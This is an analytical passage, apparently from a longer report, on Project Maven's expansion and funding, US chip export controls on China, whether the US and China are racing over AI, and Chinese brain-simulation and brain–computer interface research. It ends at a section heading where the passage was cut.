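### From Google to every combatant command

Google supplied some of the early image recognition for Project Maven. SD Québec's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) recounts how Google's role became known first inside the company and then to the public. Employees protested against working on military surveillance, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. The data-analysis company Palantir took over much of the work. The Defense Department lost a leading AI supplier within about a year of starting the project, but the project survived because other companies could do similar work.

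Soldiers then turned the detector into a much broader system. From late 2020, the 18th Airborne Corps ran exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which troops and technology companies tried out ways of finding targets with AI. After at least ten rounds, they had developed the Maven Smart System, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The system combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on a shared map. During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, which cost about $1 million a month in cloud computing.

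DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how officers use Maven now. A user clicks on an object to register it as a detection, then moves it into a workflow. The software proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon to use, and the user selects one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this replaced eight or nine separate systems. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that staff also use Maven for logistics and budgeting.

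Adoption was slow at first. In October 2022 an official complained that Congress was holding up a plan to divide the project among several agencies (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). In May 2024, seven years after Work's memo, Palantir won a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System that covered only five of the military's 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run its operations by region or function. By March 2026 every command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

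The war with Iran then sped up Maven's adoption. Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a Pentagon official who said that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said at the same conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure shows how heavily the military relied on the system, but it does not measure how many of the targets were the right ones.

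Speed makes mistakes harder to catch. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson says they are losing the ability to cross-check the information they receive. The department started with drone video in 2017 partly because errors there would do little harm. By 2026 the military was using the system's output to plan strikes, where an error could kill the wrong people.

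### The move to a permanent programme, and the money

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. It is "in as permanent a position as a program can get", an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). CJADC2 is the department's plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all the armed services.

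Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the armed services had been slow to provide training and computing power because Maven lacked this status. But Probasco thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and wondered whether formal rules would now stifle it. A former senior defence official worried about dependence on Palantir. If Maven became the main platform for command and control, the official said, that would "lock them in for a decade".

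Press reports give very different sums for Maven, partly because the figures measure different things. A contract ceiling is the most the department may order from a supplier, and a request is what the president asks Congress for. Neither is money spent. The last five rows give budget years.

| Amount | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $480 million | Palantir's Maven Smart System contract, as signed in May 2024 | Ceiling over five years |
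| Nearly $1.3 billion | The same contract, as raised in May 2025 | Ceiling to 2029 |
| Over $103 million | Mission Command Applications, 2025 | Planned spending |
| Over $240 million | Mission Command Applications, 2026 | Planned spending |
| Over $2 billion | Mission Command Applications, 2027 | Request |
| $2.3 billion | Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network, 2027 | Request |
| $58.5 billion | AI and joint command systems, 2027 | Request |

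The Mission Command Applications budget line pays for Maven licences, engineers, cloud computing and other companies' software. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports that more than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would widen access to Maven. The $2.3 billion also includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate system for sharing information about targets. The two requests almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count much of the same money twice.

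Maven and the Joint Fires Network account for only 4% of the $58.5 billion. *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists most of the rest: $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure; $6.8 billion to put AI into the department's existing equipment and office systems; and $2.2 billion for AI research. The department wants government-owned data centres because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones. Officials call the shortage of secure computing power one of their biggest challenges.

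The $46 billion is the least certain part. The administration asked for it as one-time money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Novelly (2026) reported in *'A terrible risk'* that by June, senior senators doubted another such bill for defence would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee later moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time defence requests into its ordinary annual bill, according to its summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is about a fifth of the $350 billion requested through reconciliation. The bill is only a recommendation, and every 2027 figure in the table remains a request until Congress passes a defence budget.

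Permanent status has not made the programme easier to follow. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven. Stanley's office had just become the Super Intelligence Office, because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". An anonymous source told Vincent that the programme's director had left and several other senior jobs were empty.

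### Half a classifier and half a brain

Civilian agencies can use imperfect classifiers too. A tax office could use one to rank returns by how suspicious they look, then have auditors examine those at the top. If one in five of those returns were false, compared with one in fifty overall, the auditors would find ten times as many false returns as they would by choosing the same number at random. Today's brain models are much less useful to such agencies.

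| User | A classifier that is often wrong | A partly complete brain emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Picks out video for analysts to check | Might help research on brain injuries |
| Tax office | Ranks returns for auditors to check | No obvious use |
| Intelligence agency | Sorts photographs, recordings and documents | Might suggest better learning software |

The difference lies partly in how errors spread. If a classifier mislabels one photograph, the error does not affect the next, and an agency can measure the error rate by checking a sample. In an emulation, each state of the brain determines the next, so a mistake in the rules can alter everything that follows. Real brains tolerate a good deal of noise, so a small mistake might do no harm. But an emulated analyst that could not form memories would lose track of a case while reading the file. Checking the analyst's conclusions would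 not make up for this, because few of them would be useful.

The comparison is slightly unfair to emulation. A car detector is unfinished only compared with human-level AI, and it may detect cars perfectly well. Brain research has useful by-products too, and the American government funded some of them, including DARPA's work on brain implants and IARPA's mapping of mouse cortex. But an implant can treat a soldier without bringing a working emulation much closer. Maven's spending did more for AI in general. Other defence projects could reuse its graphics processors and data-labelling methods, and the military later added language models to the same platform.

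Maven is not evidence that useful partial results would have been enough without a commercial market, because the department took its methods from an industry that, by Cukor's figure, had invested $36 billion in the previous year. A government that had to invent image recognition would not have had it working in six months. Still, the department bought Maven to help with a backlog of video, not for sales or economic growth, and a tool that was right 60% of the time could help.

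The project also did not begin as part of a race between states. Its adversary, Islamic State, had no deep learning programme. Cukor did say in 2017 that "we are in an AI arms race", but he went on to describe competition among internet companies. Rival states became a more pressing concern once the software worked. Allen pointed out that the United States had kept stealth and precision-guided weapons largely to itself for nearly four decades, whereas researchers published much of the best AI work freely online. He considered China's new plan a credible challenge to the American lead. Another army could download similar algorithms, but it would still need labelled data and, as Maven's team had found, many graphics processors to make them work.

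## Chip export controls and the competition since ChatGPT

Project Maven's team found in 2017 that it could do little without graphics processors. In 2022 the US government moved to keep the best ones from China. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD received notices in late August limiting what they could ship. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

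### What the 2022 rules covered

The technical definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score multiplies speed by precision:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

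A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reaches 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs 312 trillion at 16 bits and scores 4,992. The condition about exchanging data reflects the way developers train a large model, spreading it over thousands of chips that must constantly share their results. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of the A100 with slower connections, which the condition did not cover.

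The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted equipment for supercomputers and chip factories. The factory limits below are from its 2022 press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. A smaller number of nanometres means finer circuits.

| Destination in China | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) at 64 bits, within about 1,200 cubic metres |
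| Factory for processors | 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, with three-dimensional transistors |
| Factory for working memory (DRAM) | 18 nanometres or finer |
| Factory for storage memory (NAND) | 128 layers or more |

Because Nvidia's best chips are made in Taiwan, a ban on shipments from American ports would have achieved little, so the bureau claimed authority over chips made anywhere with certain American software or technology. Americans also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips. The bureau extended the restrictions to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on a trade blacklist, including iFlytek, the speech company that China had put on its national AI team in 2017. Officials said they would deny most licence applications by default.

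American officials gave military and human rights reasons for the controls. They said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. They also noted that China had announced its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal in the State Council's 2017 plan. These stated reasons are limited evidence that the motives weren't commercial, because American law allows such controls for national security and foreign policy, and officials would have cited those grounds whatever their motives. Better evidence is that the controls cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets.

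### Four years of changes

The controls have not tightened steadily since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | US revises the chip thresholds and requires licences for Chinese-owned companies in any country |
| January 2025 | Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits |
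| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the much faster H200 |
| January 2026 | US starts to judge H200 applications case by case |
| August 2026 | China lets in the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops H200 shipments; US restricts remote use of chips |

Trump allowed the H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. It allows case-by-case review of chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order and that China will get no more than half as many chips of that model as buyers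 in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment.

According to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licences are thought to allow each Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that the Chinese government requires most of them to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each by November, while some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed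 chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced without explanation that it had stopped shipping them.

The latest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers renting chips. Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to receive the chips in any country, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, but it was less clear whether they could use chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing power in total across its chips, or roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

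The bureau also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers smuggling through those countries a particular risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that the rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The firm sees a four-year trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

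### Why chips can be withheld, and what emulation would need

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of training data, but not a chip, and a leading model needs many chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. A government with influence over those two companies can therefore affect how many chips a rival gets. Because chips can be counted, a government can also set a numerical limit, such as the one at half of American sales.

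Some chips still get past export controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes $12 billion of reported deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. A longer ban also gives the rival more reason to make its own chips. By August 2026, James thought Chinese-made chips had already taken the Chinese market from Nvidia.

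Emulation would need some of the same hardware as deep learning. Schons estimates that a human-scale brain model would need 20,000 graphics processors, which is about 26 times the new limit on remote use if the processors are H200s. The 2022 definition of a restricted chip also lists "spiking units", circuits that imitate the firing of neurons, so a fast enough neuromorphic chip would need a licence too. The United States could therefore make it harder for China to run a finished human emulation, but it could do little to stop China from developing one, because researchers lack recordings from living brains and the rules that neurons follow, which they can't buy from a supplier.

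Export controls on microscopes look more promising, since scanning a human brain quickly would take thousands of them. But researchers can now scan brains with light microscopes, which hospitals and universities everywhere buy for ordinary work, so a ban would greatly harm medicine. Even under a ban, a laboratory could start with a fly or fish brain, using the microscopes it already had.

Skilled people are the scarcest input to brain emulation, and a government could try to stop its own experts from working abroad. It could also close its brain data to foreigners, but the United States has left its mouse brain map open to everyone. Governments have less to withhold in emulation than in deep learning, but that cannot fully explain their openness.

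### The money came afterwards

Officials' stated reasons for the chip export controls all concerned things China could already do with advanced computing, such as simulating weapons or recognising faces. ChatGPT's revenue cannot have prompted the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after them. Officials also cannot have been prompted by a belief that human-level AI was near, at least if they listened to researchers, who still thought it was decades away.

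This does not rule out the commercial explanation. Deep learning had earned money in search engines and advertising systems for years before ChatGPT, and demand for Nvidia's chips had made them good enough to be worth restricting. Nvidia, rather than any government, designed the A100. If companies had not been buying such chips in large numbers, Washington would have had far less to withhold.

The sums have since grown much larger. The writer Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Professional-standard forecasters had expected them to reach $90 billion by the end of the year.

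Investors are spending before this income arrives. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Stargate, an American data-centre project backed by technology companies and endorsed by Trump, has a planned cost of $500 billion. The planned sum is more than ten times the $46 billion that the Pentagon requested for its own computing infrastructure in 2027. A government that wants its country to have more computing power than a rival can now let private companies pay for most of it. Nobody would fund emulation this way, because it has no customers to repay the investment.

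Commercial success may have helped start the competition between states, but it also weakens the controls, because a company with tens of billions of dollars at stake will argue for selling to the rival. Nvidia did so successfully in 2025. Trump allowed the H200 sales after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, AsiaOne reports.

### What each government is doing now

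The title of the Trump administration's main AI policy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, includes the words "Winning the Race". Officials wrote that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Democrats use similar language. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said of AI development that "America — not China — must lead the world". At a Senate hearing that May, Ted Cruz, a Republican, said America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that the idea of an arms race has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

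In 2026 the administration became less willing to let American AI companies advance without supervision. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had developed to restrict Chinese buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order says it does not create a licensing system. These actions show that the administration cared about more than speed, and it may have regarded AI models as something like weapons.

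Chinese companies have found a way to benefit from American models without American chips. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. If the American official is right, every improvement in American models also helps their Chinese competitors, however well the chip controls work.

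China's own policy puts more weight on using AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through research, industry, consumer goods and public services. Its targets for take-up of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This continues the approach of the 2017 plan. There is also money for developers. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of AI investment, and the government has told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, according to reports cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

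### Whether this is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University who studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks the race is largely a story that Americans tell. The usual goal in that story is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies are racing towards AGI while China pursues long-term development. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines*, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", and that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation.

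There is good evidence that the story of an AI race with China has been useful. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the China specialist Samm Sacks said of Washington in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a race to AGI is under way.

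Self-interest cannot explain everything, however. The US government imposed the 2022 controls even though the companies with the most to lose were American. In China, the founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot want to build AGI, even if officials care more about factories and hospitals. Countries can also compete over a technology without agreeing on where it leads. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, but states have often built up weapons against each other with no end point in view.

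Much of the disagreement is therefore about AGI, but a race between states does not have to be about AGI. The three signs of a race can be checked without knowing what either government thinks about it.

| Sign of a race | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Officials name the rival | Often, in both parties | Less openly; the 2017 plan singled out no country |
| Spending responds to the rival | About $52 billion for chip-making in the CHIPS Act of 2022; larger sums are private | Heavy support for home-made chips |
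| Government withholds inputs | Chip controls since 2022, partly relaxed in 2025–26 | Export licences since 2023 for gallium and germanium, metals used in chips |

All three signs are present on the American side, and the October 2022 controls are the clearest. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the H200 sales as a reason to think Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, which seems right. The administration may have been competing by trying to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, but a government that feared losing a race to AGI would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware in return for a 25% fee.

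China's measures look more like a response to American pressure than an attempt to reach AGI first, but China is still responding to a rival. Although 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong and Chinese companies were short of computing power, the government held back most of the chips so that domestic chip-makers could grow. It accepted slower AI development now to make its chip supply harder to cut off later, which makes little sense unless it expects the competition to last.

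So the American and Chinese governments are racing over deep learning, competing for chips, industrial strength and military uses. The evidence that they are racing to build AGI is much weaker, especially on the Chinese side. That evidence could become stronger without any change in the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States already is, and American officials have said since 2025, in the title of their AI plan, that the country is in a race.

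## China's brain programme, whole-brain simulations and brain–computer interfaces

If any government is working towards emulation, it is probably China's. In May 2016 President Xi Jinping told an assembly of scientists that connectomics was "at the scientific forefront for understanding brain function" and would help guide the development of intelligent technology. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain.

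### What the American analysts counted

*China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) quotes Xi's speech as evidence that China wants to merge AI with neuroscience. The study is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University.

People use the term "brain-inspired AI" loosely, so Hannas and colleagues separate a weak form from a strong one. Weak brain-inspired AI reproduces a mental skill, such as picking out an object from its background, whether or not the software works as a brain does. Strong brain-inspired AI runs accurate mathematical descriptions of brain processes. The strong form is closer to emulation, but an accurate model of a single small circuit would also fit the definition.

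To measure the effort, they searched Chinese-language journals from 2010 to 2019. The first search returned about 22,000 documents, from which they removed papers that only touched on the subject.

| Papers published | 2010 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired AI | 8 | 102 | 112 |
| Connectomics | 64 | 105 | 79 |
| Brain–computer interfaces | 53 | 67 | 112 |

The jump in brain-inspired AI research coincided with new government money, and some of the increase may be existing work that was relabelled. Jennifer Wang, a neuroscientist who assessed the research for CSET, wrote that provincial institutes were happy to take the extra funds and continue with what they were already doing. Wang also found a core of scientists with a genuine interest in the field. The analysts could place 352 of the 561 brain-inspired papers under ten topics, which included attention, planning and neuromorphic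 computing but not emulation. The count also omits English-language papers, where Chinese groups published their best-known brain models.

Hannas and colleagues also surveyed Chinese researchers, and 74% of those who replied expected brain-inspired AI to lead to human-level AI someday. Only 49 of nearly 850 people completed the survey, which was conducted in early 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

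Emulation features more prominently in CSET's next study, *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which describes three Chinese routes to general AI: mainstream machine learning, brain–computer interfaces, and brain-inspired research "including whole-brain emulation ('connectomics')". That phrase treats a map of the brain and a working model of it as the same thing. The study lists ten institutions under the brain-inspired heading, chosen for their standing, publications and declared aims. They work on memory, brain imaging, chips, maps and even language models, but the study does not describe any of them as trying to copy a whole brain in software. It mentions emulation again near the end, in a list of developments that American analysts should watch for. Its clearest reference to uploading minds concerns a private institute that the gaming entrepreneur Chen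 Tianqiao and his wife founded at the California Institute of Technology.

The CSET analysts wanted Washington to fund a permanent unit to monitor Chinese science, which gave them a reason to stress overlooked threats. But they were fairly careful. In 2020 they found no sign that a breakthrough to human-level AI was imminent, and in 2022 they warned that hype about China could cause a dangerous and unnecessary arms race.

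### The China Brain Project

The Chinese government approved the China Brain Project in March 2016 as a 15-year programme. Its scientists describe the plan as "one body, two wings". The body is research into how the brain produces thought. One wing is the treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing, including brain–computer interfaces.

In 2016 Pu Muming, the neuroscientist most closely associated with the project, and five colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by Hannas and colleagues, that its computing wing aimed to "simulate in principle the mechanisms and architecture of the brain" in order to make a more general AI. The words "in principle" make this a plan for brain-inspired AI, not for emulation. An older project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for ten years from 2012 to map how groups of cells work together. An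 emulation would need something close to a description of every connection and the activity of every cell, and the project's leaders wrote more explicitly that they aimed for neither.

*Nature* reported in 2022 that the China Brain Project had an estimated 5 billion yuan (about $746 million) for the five years from 2021. That is about $150 million a year, or a quarter of what the American BRAIN Initiative received in 2022. But Chinese cities and institutes also spend heavily. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing was expected to cost $56 million a year at full size, and a "brain intelligence" park in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion, with another $2.85 billion due by the end of 2022. The park develops commercial technology and keeps cloned monkeys for research, so most of its money probably doesn't go to brain mapping.

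Individual research grants were much smaller. Hannas and colleagues found from incomplete records that China's main science foundation gave connectomics projects $5.4 million in 2018 and 2019 together, and brain-inspired AI $4.5 million. They left out two unusually large grants, worth $13 million, for brain imaging in Wuhan.

Brain mapping has a by-product that could interest a government. Wang noted that software that follows a neuron through thousands of images could also help to analyse satellite and surveillance pictures. But as with neuromorphic chips, a government could pay for this software directly, without funding brain mapping.

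### A simulation as large as a human brain

The Fudan simulation comes closer in size to a human brain emulation than any other. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The team wanted "a model to emulate the human brain as much as possible". Part of their funding came from Shanghai's government and from the national megaprojects for 2030, which include the China Brain Project.

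They started with MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, who runs the Fudan institute. These scans do not show individual cells. The team divided Feng's brain into about 24,000 blocks, averaging 3.6 million neurons each, and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Another type of scan, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, showed how likely any two blocks were to be connected, but not which way the signals travel. Software then drew the individual connections at random to fit these probabilities and general anatomy. The result has roughly the large-scale layout of Feng's brain, but none of its connections is known to match one between two of his neurons.

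Every neuron follows the same simple equation:

C(dV/dt) = −g(V − V₀) + I

V is the cell's voltage, and I is the current arriving from other neurons, background noise and any outside input. C sets how quickly the voltage responds, and g sets how quickly it leaks back towards the resting level V₀. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

The team then adjusted the strength of the connections until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals, the sign of brain activity that MRI scanners measure, resembled Feng's. They did this on a smaller version with 200 million neurons and used the results to set the full network. For a brain at rest, the simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the fitting procedure kept adjusting the model to follow those same real signals, so the correlation is less impressive than it sounds.

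The team also gave the model a harder test, using a visual task in which one of the researchers lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The model could not take pictures as input, so the team estimated from the scan what activity had reached the visual cortex and fed that in. The correlation across the whole brain fell to 0.53. The team could still predict the ratings from the simulated activity with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Signals therefore seem to spread through the model somewhat as they do through a brain. But the team derived the formula for turning activity into ratings from the volunteer's real scans and ratings in the same task, so the model did not produce the ratings by itself.

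Lu and colleagues' model took 65 to 119 seconds to compute each second of brain activity, depending on how often the neurons fired. According to Schons, it covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take ten hours at the slowest speed. Most of the delay came from processors waiting for messages from one another. The average neuron had about 600 synapses, too few by a factor of five to ten. Lu and colleagues estimate that ten times as many synapses would require about nine times the hardware, or roughly 126,000 of the same processors. The model cannot learn because its connections never change.

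This makes it a brain simulation and not an emulation, and more processors would not change that. Feng seems to agree about the difficulty. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review of "digital twin" brains, which are models of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. The review, which Feng discusses, argues that a model's quality depends on how much of the living brain scientists can measure, and not simply on how many neurons they simulate. Feng distinguishes the longer-term vision from what the models can do now, which is to reproduce selected features of a brain.

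### A worm model that steers a robot

BAAIWorm, another Chinese model from December 2024, is tiny but far more detailed. Lei Ma's team at Peking University announced it in the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It is named after the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which has also built a large language model.

The model contains 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, joined by 1,901 connections taken from the real connectome. Each neuron has a realistic shape, divided into sections with their own voltages, and the model includes 14 families of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles cross a cell's membrane. The team used recordings of activity across the worm's brain to help make the network behave realistically. The virtual neurons drive a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. As the body moves, the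 chemicals around it change, which alters the signals to its sensory neurons and, in turn, its next movements.

BAAIWorm can steer by chemical signals, as a real worm does to find food. Zanichelli and colleagues say the rest of the nervous system and other kinds of behaviour still need to be modelled. BAAIWorm is therefore a partial model of a very simple animal, but its method is much closer to emulation than the Fudan simulation's because its wiring comes from real worms.

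It may also have produced something useful outside biology. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, used the 136 neurons to help control a robot arm. An ordinary neural network turned camera images into currents for the worm's sensory neurons, and a second turned the voltages of its motor neurons into arm movements. Qian and colleagues trained these two networks for each task but kept the strengths of the worm's connections fixed.

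The arm had to push a cup. In normal conditions, the worm-based controller succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 and 14 for two standard deep learning methods. After the team switched off three lamps, it still succeeded 15 times, compared with eight and zero for the others. When the team replaced the worm circuit with other kinds of network and kept the rest, performance dropped sharply.

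A robot that keeps working when the lights change would interest an army or a factory owner, so this is the best case so far of emulation research yielding an intermediate product. But the evidence covers only one task on one real arm, with 20 attempts in each condition. The team also didn't report a test with the worm's connections shuffled, so it is hard to know whether the real wiring helped or whether any network of equally detailed neurons would have done as well. If the wiring makes no difference, engineers could get the same benefit without mapping an animal.

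### Interfaces, patients and industrial policy

Brain–computer interfaces, like the deep brain stimulation that DARPA chose to fund, do not depend on emulation research. Electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity, and software learns which patterns go with which intention, such as moving a cursor left. Electrodes on the scalp are safe but give blurred signals. Electrodes inside the brain give clearer signals, but they require surgery and can scar the tissue.

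An imperfect interface can still be valuable. One of the fastest scalp systems of 2017, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, transmitted 6.3 bits a second, enough in theory for about 80 letters a minute. Even a much slower system would help someone who can neither speak nor move.

The United States historically led in brain–computer interfaces, partly because it wanted to help wounded soldiers. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant in a patient in January 2024, and about a dozen patients had one by September 2025. Xu Minpeng of Tianjin University acknowledged that Chinese researchers were strong in scalp devices but behind in implants, according to Hannas and colleagues. In March 2025, doctors in Shanghai implanted a Chinese device in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games with it.

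The Chinese government then treated brain–computer interfaces as an industry. Its health insurance agency created billing categories in March 2025 so that hospitals could charge for fitting them. That summer the industry ministry and six other government bodies published a plan calling for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. In October the Communist Party's leaders named interfaces, quantum technology and nuclear fusion among the industries they wanted to become new sources of growth under the next five-year plan.

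American officials have relied more on private investors, who put $650 million into Neuralink in June 2025. But they had considered denying brain–computer interfaces to rivals in October 2021, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later wrote the AI chip rules, asked the public whether it should restrict their export. That December the Commerce Department put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on a trade blacklist, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry".

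There are therefore only faint signs of a state race. American officials blacklisted Chinese institutions over military biotechnology in general, and they asked about export controls but did not impose them. Chinese officials defined their targets by China's standing in the world and did not name the United States. Companies have been more direct. NeuraMatrix, which Tsinghua University helped start in 2019, was inspired by Neuralink and said openly that it wanted to enhance healthy people's minds. A joint venture of the speech company iFlytek lists security and military uses alongside care for the elderly.

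The race over brain–computer interfaces, though faint, counts against the idea that governments ignored emulation because they distrusted neuroscientists. Officials who had given up on brain science after the troubles of Europe's Human Brain Project would probably not have set industrial targets for brain implants. They may still have distrusted more ambitious promises like Markram's, which were harder to check than whether a paralysed patient can move a cursor. Interfaces also have prospective customers, so comparing them with emulation does not show whether sales or usefulness matters more to governments.

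### A second route to general AI?

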